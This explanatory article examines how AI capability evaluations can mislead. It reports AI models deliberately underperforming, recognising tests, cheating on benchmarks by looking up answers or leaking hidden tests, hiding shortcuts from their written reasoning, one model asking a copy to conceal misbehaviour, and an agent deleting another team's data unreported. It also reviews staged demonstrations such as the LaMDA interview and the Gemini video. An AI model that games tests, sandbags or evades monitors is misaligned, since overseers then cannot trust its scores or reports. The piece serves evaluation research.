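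A model trained with reinforcement learning could still hide an ability by never producing a success for the software to reward, which Hubinger calls exploration hacking. It can't do that if the tester supplies the right answers, splits the questions at random, trains the model on one part and tests it on the other. To keep the ability hidden, the model would have to think in ways that deliberately interfere with its own training, which Hubinger calls gradient hacking. He expects this to be so difficult that testers can trust the method until models are well beyond human ability. His exceptions include models that can alter their own weights or record commitments in a database, though a tester could switch off such tools during fine-tuning.

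A commenter objected that reinforcement learning might sometimes reveal more than training on human examples. In the video game Q*bert, a model trained to copy people might never reach 3 million points because it can't master all the skills an expert uses, while a model learning by trial and error might find a bug that gives it the points. The reply agreed and distinguished two capabilities, doing a task as people do it and finding any way to do it. The second is what matters to someone worried about a cyberattack, so a model's failure after training on human examples isn't enough to rule the attack out.

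The later experiments mostly support Hubinger where good examples exist. Greenblatt and colleagues' mathematics results show how reinforcement learning fails when a model almost never succeeds. The attention-head study isn't strong evidence against Hubinger, because he had in mind training on a large random share of the test's own questions. But none of the password-locked models was trying to resist training, so their quick recovery doesn't test the assumption that a model can't interfere with its own training.

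His strongest method also requires someone to supply the right answers. For a research problem that no person can solve, a tester may have to use weaker examples or reinforcement learning, both of which worked less well on locked models.

### Evaluation awareness in released models

Models are getting better at recognising tests, which strategic sandbagging depends on. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 records of conversations and tasks, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which came from tests. Given one record of each kind, the weakest models would rate the test as more test-like about 76% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 would do so 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones.

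These figures depend partly on the questions the researchers ask. Questions that worked well for one model could work badly for another, and all the models rated tasks done by Claude Opus 4.5 as looking more like real use. Internal measurements of evaluation awareness have a similar problem. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) warns that probe scores partly reflect the wording the experimenter used to build the probes.

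Recognising a test when asked is also different from thinking about it unprompted. OpenAI replayed about 54,000 of its own programming tasks and found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of runs, up from 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In scenarios that the outside evaluator Apollo Research designed to tempt Astra into deception or sabotage, the rate was 41.1%, and 50.6% at the highest reasoning setting. Apollo therefore concluded that Astra's low rate of misbehaviour was not strong evidence about how well aligned it was.

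That conclusion concerns good behaviour. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would, but it doesn't necessarily have a reason to score worse. It may even score higher, as when Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the web-search benchmark BrowseComp and found the answer key.

There is little direct evidence about how signs of being tested affect a model's capability scores. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) gave the open model GPT-OSS-20B the same tasks with and without wording that suggested a test. The test-like wording made its reasoning longer and its style more cautious, but accuracy changed only slightly and inconsistently. The result comes from one fairly small model, and the wording didn't generally give it a reason to hide an ability.

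Anthropic tried suppressing the internal activity associated with evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6, according to the system card quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*. This modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, such as helping with misuse, and had limited effects on other evaluations. The increase in help with misuse is hard to interpret, because considering whether a request is a test may help the model recognise harmful requests in real use.

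Models can score lower when a prompt gives them a reason to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes experiments in which models did worse than usual after being told that high scores would lead to restrictions on their use. OpenAI reports that Astra, when instructed to underperform, can do so undetected by its monitors. These results show that models can deliberately underperform, but not how often released models do so when nobody has suggested it.

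*Propensities Please* (2026) describes a way to measure how much a reason to underperform affects a model whose true ability is unknown. The researchers give the model harmless questions, sometimes with a note saying that they belong to a test of dangerous capabilities. If the model scores lower with the note, its score without the note shows some of the ability it was hiding. But the researchers' own prompt gives the model a motive to underperform, and a model that treated every test as one of dangerous capabilities would show no difference.

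Developers also look for sandbagging in transcripts. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic says it used a model to check 1,000 transcripts from Claude Opus 4.6's dangerous-capability tests for sandbagging or refusals. Mowshowitz doubts that a model clever enough to hide an ability would reliably mention this in its reasoning. The blue team found nothing suspicious in Cedar's transcripts, which supports his doubt, but the red team had trained Cedar directly to underperform, so it had no need to reason about doing so.

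### A model that chooses to underperform

A model that decided for itself to hide an ability would have to work out when to do so, which skills to hide and how badly to perform. A password-locked model follows a rule it learned in training. Taylor and colleagues suggest that real sandbagging could therefore be easier to catch, because the planning may appear in the model's written reasoning or internal activity. They suggest it could also be harder to remove, because the model might perform well whenever it suspects that it is being trained and hide the ability at other times. Their experiments can't show which is more likely.

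The skills in these experiments were also unusually easy to check, because most tests had clear right answers. Research and long projects don't have such clear answers, so a tester may struggle to say what full effort would have looked like. The researchers had often trained the full skill into the model shortly before hiding it, which may have made the skill easier to bring back.

Testers of a released model have no password that reveals its true score. If fine-tuning raises performance, the model could do more than the first test showed. If it doesn't, either the model has no hidden ability or the fine-tuning failed to bring it out, and experiments on locked models don't show how likely each explanation is for a model that nobody trained to hide anything. The developer can at least say whether anything in training rewarded poor performance, and METR asked OpenAI about training in its checklist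 for GPT-5.

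## Checking how an answer was reached

A model with tools can reach an unintended solution even when no test material leaked into its training data. It can find the answer key during the test or make the scoring software report a success. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built an agent that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified by making every test report a pass.

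The transcript usually shows when this has happened, but a tester has to keep it, know what to look for, and judge how far to trust what the model wrote about its own work.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and the BrowseComp answers

BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Anthropic gave them to Claude Opus 4.6 in a multi-agent scaffold, where one copy of the model divided up the work and other copies did the searching. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model first reported a score of 86.81%. In March 2026, a month after publication, an improved check of the transcripts found eleven unintended solutions that the original check missed. Anthropic blocked the sources of the leaked answers and reran those eleven problems. Claude still got eight of them right, so the corrected score is 86.57%.

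In two of the eleven cases, Claude had identified the test. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test*, the model ran hundreds of unsuccessful searches, then began to suspect from the oddly specific wording that the question came from a benchmark. It worked out which one, found the encrypted answers and decoded them. It checked one answer with an ordinary web search before submitting it, and submitted the other directly. It tried the same approach on 16 more problems, but technical obstacles stopped it.

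The correction of 0.24 points is smaller than the standard error, which is about 1 point for a score at this level on 1,266 questions. But nobody could have made the correction from the final answers alone, because a decoded answer contains the same words as a researched one.

The size of the correction also depends on how the tester handles the suspect runs. In the single-agent version of the test, Anthropic marked three newly discovered unintended solutions as wrong without rerunning the problems. Treating the eleven multi-agent cases the same way would have lowered the score to 85.94%. Rerunning them is fairer, since a model that finds a shortcut may also be able to do the task without it. The same review also flagged eleven multi-agent solutions by the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic reports that this model solved only five of those problems on the rerun.

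Anthropic didn't treat the decoding as misbehaviour, because it hadn't restricted how the model could search. The two runs are good evidence that Claude can identify a test and get past the protection on the test's answers, but poor evidence that it can track down obscure facts.

### Cybersecurity puzzles with published solutions

Kouremetis and colleagues found a much larger effect. They tested 22 models on 23 medium-difficulty puzzles from Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark in which the model must exploit a weakness in a small target system and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. The puzzles come from competitions held between 2022 and 2024. People have since published solutions online, and the models could search the web.

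Each model tried each puzzle once under each of three prompts. The first didn't mention cheating. The second told the model to exploit the actual weakness and not to search for the solution or read the flag from the test's files. The third listed the prohibited actions in detail, said the evaluation was monitored, and threatened automatic failure.

The researchers audited all 1,518 runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read each transcript, and a program searched it for suspicious queries and commands. Claude reconsidered the cases where the two disagreed, and a person settled any that remained unresolved. The researchers added the program because Claude tended to miss brief signs of cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages, and the average transcript had about 111. They left 23 runs out of the results because, under the second prompt, Grok 4.20 mostly stopped without attempting the puzzles.

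| Prompt | Runs with an attempt to cheat | Puzzles passed | Puzzles passed without cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 33.0% | 41.5% | 26.1% |
| Rule against cheating | 18.6% | 42.2% | 36.0% |
| Detailed rule and threat | 8.5% | 36.6% | 34.4% |

When no rule prohibited cheating, 78 of the 210 passes involved it. Kouremetis and colleagues conclude that cheating inflated scores by up to five times. In the most extreme case, GPT-5.4 passed ten puzzles, but only two without cheating.

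That conclusion holds only if the models couldn't have solved the puzzles on which they cheated. Results from the other prompts suggest that they often could. GPT-5.4 solved nine puzzles cleanly once the prompt included the simpler rule. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 puzzles without a rule, 8 of them cleanly, and 20 with the rule, all cleanly, so its raw score without a rule was a much better guide to its ability than its clean score. Across all the models, the clean pass rate with a rule was 34% to 36%, so the raw rate of 41.5% was probably about 6 or 7 points too high, rather than 15.

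Even this estimate is rough. Kouremetis and colleagues calculate that two runs of the same model can differ by about four puzzles through chance alone. A pass with no suspicious actions in the transcript may also come from a solution the model memorised in training.

"Cheating" is a harsh word for what the models did under the first prompt. They had a search tool and no instruction against looking up solutions, and 161 of the 167 attempts involved a web search. A security professional with the same tool and instructions might well have done the same. The lookups still matter for measuring capability, because downloading the solution to an old puzzle is little evidence that a model could break into a system nobody has written about.

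Even when the prompt gave the strictest instructions, eight models passed at least one puzzle by cheating. Runs in which a model searched for solutions fell from 161 to 25, but runs in which a model looked for the flag in its own test environment rose from 15 to 20. In seven runs, the model referred to the rule and then broke it. Kouremetis and colleagues recommend such prompts as an easy first step, but say that testers also need to cut off internet access, isolate the test environment or use unpublished puzzles.

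### Why earlier audits found less

CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found cheating in about 0.3% of Cybench transcripts. Adam Stein, Davis Brown and colleagues found it in 16 of 464 successful runs, or 3.4%. Kouremetis and colleagues offer several reasons why their own result differs from these. They counted failed attempts as well as successful ones, and they included searches of the test environment. They also flagged any web search that named the puzzle or the competition, even when they couldn't confirm that the model had downloaded a solution. Earlier testers may also have told models not to cheat.

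Of these reasons, the instructions seem to explain the most of the difference from Stein and colleagues' result. Under the strictest prompt, cheating accounted for 5.9% of successful runs, close to their 3.4%. The looser rule for flagging searches may explain some of the remaining difference, because a model can search for a competition by name and find nothing useful. Including searches of the test environment adds little, since only 6 of the 167 attempts under the first prompt involved no web search. Counting failed attempts can't explain the difference, because the comparable figure here, 37.1%, is also a share of successful runs.

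AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, also supports this explanation. Every model AISI checked had tried to cheat on its cybersecurity tests, which set out what the model may and may not do. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the rates, based on 475 runs per model. Three of those models also appear in Kouremetis and colleagues' study, with 23 runs under each prompt.

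| Model | No rule | Rule | Detailed rule and threat | AISI's tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 56.5% | 30.4% | 8.7% | 14.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.5% | 21.7% | 4.3% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.7% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 11.4% |

The tasks differ, so the comparison is approximate, but AISI's rates are much closer to the rates with a rule than to those without one.

Readers of published scores often can't tell whether anyone checked for cheating. Four of the developers that Kouremetis and colleagues studied test cybersecurity skills, and none of their safety reports mentioned auditing those results for cheating. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.7 excludes cheated runs from its programming scores but doesn't describe a similar check for cybersecurity.

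Evaluators also need to check how models reach their answers on programming tests. Kouremetis and colleagues cite an audit by the company Datacurve, which flagged 18% to 25% of Claude Opus passes on SWE-Bench Pro because the model had exploited the project's version history. This suggests that when a task's tests demand unstated details, a model can pass without memorising or guessing them if the history contains the official fix, because it can copy them from there.

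### GPT-5.6 Sol under three counting rules

Once testers find cheating, they still have to decide how to count it. METR (2026) faced this problem in June when it measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at a 50% success rate, rather than the 80% AISI uses. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. On one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

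| How METR counts the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

A model's measured success rate can vary widely depending on how the tester scores cheating. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves two honestly, fails two and cheats on six. Its success rate is 20% if the tester counts cheating as failure, 80% if they count it as success, and 50% if they leave those six tasks out.

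Each rule depends on an assumption about what the model would have done without the shortcut. Counting the attempts as failures assumes that it would have failed, which was often wrong in the Cybench experiment. Leaving them out gives a fair estimate only if the model cheats as often on tasks it could have solved as on those it couldn't. If it cheats mainly when stuck, the remaining tasks will make it look too capable. In METR's case, leaving them out also left no data for several informative long tasks, which helps explain an upper limit of 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

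If cheating counts as success, the test measures whether the model can get a passing result by any means. This may interest someone who worries about models breaking out of their test environments, but a company that needs working software has no use for a program that passes its tests only by cheating. The best solution is probably to close the loophole and run the task again, as Anthropic did for BrowseComp. Rerunning is expensive for tasks that take hours, and the model may find another loophole.

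The choice of rule also affects how Sol compares with its rivals. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours puts Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. Either of the other estimates would put it far ahead of Opus 4.6. METR doesn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement, so it relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared with it to conclude that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks.

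### How much cheating varies

Models differ greatly in how often they cheat, so some scores need more checking than others. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats on ordinary tasks. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The two Google models differ so much that knowing a model's developer doesn't help much in predicting how often it will cheat.

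Gray Swan's definition covers more than tricks that raise a test score. In one example, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. The agent did free up space, so the case shows bad judgement about side effects more than a lack of ability.

A model's cheating rate in one set of tests may not hold in another. Kouremetis and colleagues cite earlier work by METR in which leading models cheated in 0.7% of runs on a general set of tasks but in more than 30% on research engineering tasks. METR also believes that the wording of the task and the prompts in the scaffold affect the rate.

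Other agents can also influence whether an agent cheats. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents, some of which could see their teammates' submissions. When the shared record was empty and agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated, compared with 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat later on a new problem with an empty record (70% compared with 32%). Testing agents alone could therefore badly underestimate how often they cheat in a team, and testers would also need to know what an agent had seen before the test began.

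*AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) discusses a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models went outside a test to get a passing score.

### Whether to believe the transcript

The scaffold records a model's actions, but the model writes the reasoning. That reasoning can make an audit much easier, as when GPT-5.2 explicitly recalled the `edit_only` parameter. But AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 decides how much reasoning to write, and it rarely wrote any for the action that broke the rules. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

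Asking the models afterwards wasn't reliable either, because they didn't consistently acknowledge what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI thinks some of them may have misunderstood the rules, so a false denial isn't necessarily a lie.

Actions are better evidence, but reviewers can overlook them in a long transcript. AISI refined its automated monitor several times and still treats the results as a lower bound on cheating. For published capability results, its staff also review transcripts by hand. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) instead plants shortcuts in the tasks, so that software can detect when a model uses one. This avoids relying on human or AI reviewers, but it can only identify the planted shortcuts.

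Testers can even detect cheating from the score alone if a task is impossible to complete honestly. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini gave models programming tasks of this kind, so any pass had to come from a shortcut. According to Kouremetis and colleagues, stricter instructions cut the cheating rate in that experiment from over 85% to as little as 1%. AISI once created an impossible task through a mistake in the set-up. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems, which set off a security alert. Impossible tasks show how readily a model cheats, but testers can't use them to work out which of its passes on ordinary tasks were honest.

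To check how a model reached an answer, testers still need transcripts, and how much they can learn from the reasoning depends on how the developer trained the model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves became 26% more common (Google, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026). The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often throughout, which suggests that the penalty was the cause.

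Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end, an increase in line with the signs in its solutions. An auditor who relied on the written reasoning would find 89 at the start and 80 at the end, so cheating would seem to have fallen by about 10% when it had risen by 26%. An auditor who only searched for suspicious words would be further off, and might report a fall of 61%.

Reasoning that shows no cheating can come from a model that doesn't cheat or from one whose training taught it not to mention cheating. An auditor who knows whether the developer penalised the reasoning can judge much better which is more likely. METR had access to Sol's unedited reasoning, and it cites OpenAI's practice of not training against that reasoning as one reason to think more serious misbehaviour would have come to light. METR was also somewhat reassured by how obvious Sol's cheating was.

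METR adds that it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. It has some reason for this concern, since in one incident OpenAI reported to it, a model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR says an ordinary evaluation before release can't settle whether a model has become honest or just better at hiding misbehaviour, because this would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

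## Demonstrations whose staging came out later

Testers with a full transcript can see most of what a model did, but the public usually sees only an edited conversation, a video or a single score, and has to rely on the publisher's account of how the model produced it. That account is sometimes wrong or incomplete, or accurate but published where few people look.

### The LaMDA interview

In June 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine published a long conversation with LaMDA, an experimental Google chatbot. LaMDA described itself as a person, said it felt joy and loneliness, and compared being turned off to death. Lemoine had concluded it was sentient. According to his post, as reported by Time, Google put him on paid leave for sharing confidential information.

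At the start of *Is LaMDA Sentient?*, Lemoine (2022) explains that he and a collaborator made the published interview by joining several chat sessions, and that they edited some of their own prompts but never LaMDA's replies. In a more detailed internal version, Lemoine writes that the interview combines four of his conversations with five that his collaborator held two days later. They shortened the material, changed the order of some exchanges, and sometimes joined LaMDA's replies into one answer when they had prompted it to "continue". The internal version later leaked, and Business Insider's *The transcript used as evidence that a Google AI was sentient* drew attention to the editing.

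Lemoine hadn't hidden any of this from his colleagues, and he gave them links to the full transcripts. But a chatbot's reply depends on what came earlier in the conversation, so readers of a rearranged version can't tell what led to each answer.

Lemoine's questions were a bigger problem than the editing. Early on, he tells LaMDA he assumes it would like more people at Google to know that it is sentient, and asks whether that's true. Agreeing is the natural way to continue such a conversation, whether or not the chatbot feels anything. Later he tells it that the conversation is meant to convince more engineers that it is a person.

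One way to check for this is to ask without the encouragement. When the Washington Post reporter Nitasha Tiku asked LaMDA whether it thought of itself as a person, it said no. Lemoine replied that LaMDA had told her what she wanted to hear, but that would also explain the answers it gave him. His interview with LaMDA also contains statements that can't be true, such as its remark that it enjoys spending time with friends and family.

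Google said that its ethicists and technologists had reviewed Lemoine's concerns and that the evidence didn't support them. Even Lemoine didn't know exactly which model he had tested, because the interface showed only a persona called "OG LaMDA". He referred readers to a colleague who might know what was behind it. The interview is reasonable evidence that LaMDA could talk fluently about *Les Misérables* and a Zen koan, but very weak evidence that it had feelings.

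### Google's Gemini video

In December 2023 Google released a video of its new model, Gemini, apparently watching a person's hands and answering spoken questions in real time. It identified a rubber duck, followed a ball hidden under moving cups, and invented a game using a map. Google disclosed in the video's description that it had shortened the response times. Bloomberg then reported, and Google confirmed, that Google's staff had given Gemini still images and typed prompts rather than live video and speech.

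The prompts also contained more help than the video showed, according to the BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better*:

- Gemini saw a still image of the duck, and a typed prompt told it that the duck squeaked when squeezed.
- Google told Gemini which cup the ball was under at the start, then showed it images of the cups being swapped.
- In the video, the person asks Gemini to come up with a game. The actual prompt described the game, in which Gemini gives a clue to a country and the player points to it on a map, and included examples of right and wrong answers.

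Google had published this information in a blog post for developers, released with the video. Oriol Vinyals, one of Gemini's leaders, pointed to that post in his reply, which Android Authority quotes. Sissie Hsiao, a Google vice-president, told a conference that "the video is completely real" and that all the prompts and responses were real (Fortune, 2023). Her defence is hard to reconcile with the map game, because asking a model to invent a game is a different task from telling it which game to play.

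The other two examples still show some ability, since following a ball through a series of still images takes some reasoning about what happened between them. But viewers learned almost nothing from the video about whether Gemini could follow events as they happened.

### Meta's entry on the LMArena leaderboard

LMArena runs a public website, formerly called Chatbot Arena, where people type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. It turns the votes into scores. On the scale it uses, the expected chance that model A beats model B is

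P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) / 400))

so a lead of 50 points means winning about 57% of the time.

On 5 April 2025, Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* introduced two models that anyone could download. Meta said that the larger one, Llama 4 Maverick, offered good value for money and that "an experimental chat version" of it scored 1417 on LMArena. That score put Meta near the top of the leaderboard, and many people assumed it belonged to the downloadable model.

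Three days later, LMArena said that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, and The Decoder (2025) reported that the entry's answers in them tended to be longer and more heavily formatted. LMArena then tested the downloadable version, which ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to AiNews.

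Meta replied that it experiments with many versions of its models. The headline of heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* is harsher than the article supports. The article notes that LMArena didn't specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had labelled the entry "experimental". According to The Decoder, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. He was leaving on poor terms, but his account of different versions fits what LMArena found.

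People did prefer the experimental version's answers, so the score was sound evidence about that version, but developers could learn little from it about the model they were downloading. A tester could discover the difference from outputs alone, but only because Meta had released a second version for comparison.

### Reporting the best of many variants

A few weeks later, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that some companies tested many unreleased variants on LMArena and published only the scores they chose. The researchers counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4 and 10 from Google. These counts are estimates, because they identified the unnamed models partly by asking each one who had made it.

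This practice can raise a score even if all the variants are equally good, because each score depends partly on which prompts and voters a variant happens to get. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model under different names, and the copies scored 1052 and 1069. The margin of error was about 21 points either way, or a standard error of about 10.7.

If a company enters 27 variants that all have a true score of 1200, and their measured scores vary randomly around it in a bell curve, the highest measured score will on average be 2.0 standard errors too high. That is about 21 points, so the company would publish a score of about 1221. Collecting more votes per variant reduces the effect.

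| Equally good variants tested | Average rise with a margin of ±21 | Average rise with a margin of ±10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 |
| 10 | 16 | 8 |
| 27 | 21 | 10 |
| 50 | 24 | 11 |

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which agrees with the last column. It also objects that the scores of the two identical copies didn't really differ, because their margins of error overlapped. That is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company gains by picking the highest of several scores that differ only by chance.

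LMArena has a stronger case when it rejects larger estimates. The paper's summary of its simulation says that testing 10 variants adds about 100 points, but the main text says that testing 20 adds about 50. Both figures depend on how much the researchers assumed the variants differed. In a second real test, two different versions of a larger model scored 38 points apart. If such versions differ in quality, picking the higher scorer partly means picking the better model, which LMArena considers a benefit of testing.

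LMArena adds that the advantage fades as people cast new votes. If LMArena pools all the votes, an 11-point rise after 3,000 votes would shrink to about 7 points after 2,000 more and to about 1 point after 30,000 more. Under its revised policy, when a company tests more than 10 variants at once, LMArena labels the released model's score "provisional" until the model has 2,000 new votes (LMArena, 2025). In this example, about 7 of the 11 points would remain when the label came off. New votes also can't correct a score if they go to a different model from the one people download, as happened with Llama 4.

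Companies may also gain by training on the prompts that LMArena's users type. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of LMArena data in a model's fine-tuning mix from none to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena points out that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses an AI judge instead of human voters, so the result may not carry over to its own leaderboard.

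Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, as they disclose in the paper. The researchers want LMArena to publish the score of every variant and to limit how many a company can test, for example to three at a time. LMArena kept private testing, which it says is open to every developer. Readers who knew how many variants a company had tried could at least discount the published score, using a calculation like the one above.

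### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI keeps unpublished. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved over 25% of them, when no other available model could solve more than 2%. Many people assumed that no AI company had seen the problems.

*FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, drew attention to an acknowledgement that Epoch AI had added to its paper on the day of the announcement. According to the post, mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known about the funding. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI apologised in the comments. He said Epoch AI's contract had prevented it from disclosing OpenAI's role until around o3's launch, and that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems.

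Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems and had the solutions to all except a planned set of 50. Epoch AI's lead mathematician thought the o3 score was legitimate but said the organisation couldn't vouch for it before running its own test.

A promise not to train on the problems doesn't cover every way of using them. A company could compare several versions of a model on the test and continue with the best one, which would tune the model to the test without training on the answers. OpenAI denied using the problems to guide o3's development. One mathematician who had contributed problems asked how anyone could check that OpenAI had kept its word.

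When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI measured a score of about 10%. According to an article carried by BusinessGhana, the earlier score came from a version of o3 with more computing power than the released one. The lower score therefore doesn't prove that access to the problems had inflated the earlier one.

The held-out problems offer a better check. A model that benefited from OpenAI's access should do better on the problems whose solutions the company has than on the held-out ones. Epoch AI published separate results on the two sets for three later models, in *FrontierMath Tier 4*, *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Tier 4 is the hardest group of problems.

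| Model and problems | Solved where OpenAI had the solutions | Solved where it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, Tier 4 (at least once in two runs) | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

On Tier 4, all three models did better on the held-out problems, the opposite of what a leak would cause. On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 10 points lower on the held-out problems, but there are only 53 of them, so the margin of error is about 15 points. The results therefore give no good evidence that OpenAI's access raised its scores, though they can't rule out a moderate effect.

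The held-out Tier 4 problems may also have been easier, which could hide an advantage on the others. Comparing the same two groups using models from companies that didn't have the solutions would show whether the held-out problems were easier. The problems were also less reliable than they seemed, since Epoch AI released an update in June 2026 that addressed errors in 42% of them.

### GPT-5 and the Erdős problems

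Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of mathematical problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects on a website. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. Readers took this to mean that the model had proved ten new results.

Bloom called the post a dramatic misrepresentation. His site lists a problem as open if he doesn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published papers that he had missed. Weil deleted the post. Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher who had also publicised the results, acknowledged that the model had only found existing solutions but said this was still valuable. Finding them is useful because an old proof can be hard to locate if its author used different terms or didn't mention Erdős. The results were evidence that GPT-5 could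 search the mathematical literature well, but not that it could do original mathematics.

The correction applied only to those ten problems, and later models did solve open ones. When OpenAI released GPT-5.2, it said it regularly saw its models contribute solutions to previously unsolved questions. By the autumn of 2026, AI systems had settled some of the best-known open problems in computer science. Someone who judged AI only by the embarrassment of October 2025 would have badly underestimated what later systems could do.

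### Moltbook

In January 2026, the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, a social network where AI agents were supposed to write all the posts while people watched. Within days, accounts on the site had founded a religion, complained about their owners and called for channels that people couldn't read. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, compared it to science fiction. Many observers thought the agents were organising themselves.

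The security company Wiz then found that Moltbook's database was open to anyone, so outsiders could take over accounts and alter posts. Moltbook fixed the flaw within hours of hearing about it. Wiz also found that the site had no way to check whether an account belonged to an AI. Some 17,000 people owned its 1.5 million registered agents, an average of about 88 each. MIT Technology Review reported that a person had placed one widely shared post, about private channels, to advertise an app.

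A person might have written a given Moltbook post, told an agent what to write, or given an agent a personality and left it to post by itself. Only the last would be much evidence about what agents do when left alone, and even then the owner's instructions and the posts the agent had read might explain the result. A reader can't distinguish these cases from the text alone. Controlled experiments, such as Vaid's on how cheating spreads between agents, avoid this problem.

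### What a collection of cases can't show

These seven cases show that people can draw the wrong conclusion from genuine outputs, but they don't show how often this happens. People noticed them because the claims were famous and could be checked against another record, such as Google's blog post or the version of Llama 4 that anyone could download. Misleading demonstrations without such a record may never come to light, and accurate ones seldom make the news.

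To estimate how often demonstrations mislead, researchers would have to choose a set of them before knowing which were misleading, then obtain the prompts, full outputs and number of attempts for each. Companies could make this possible by keeping those records and letting an outsider inspect a random sample.

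## Tracing answers to training data and internal computation

Even a complete record of prompts and attempts doesn't show whether a model recalled its answer or worked it out. Researchers can investigate this more directly when they have access to the training data or the weights. They have found that models often do both, because they solve new problems partly by combining things they have memorised.

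### Estimating the influence of a document

The exact way to find out how much a training document contributed to an answer is to remove it, train the model again and see how much less likely the answer becomes. Nobody can afford to do this for millions of documents. Influence methods estimate the result from the finished model, using a formula of this kind:

influence = g(answer) · H⁻¹ · g(document)

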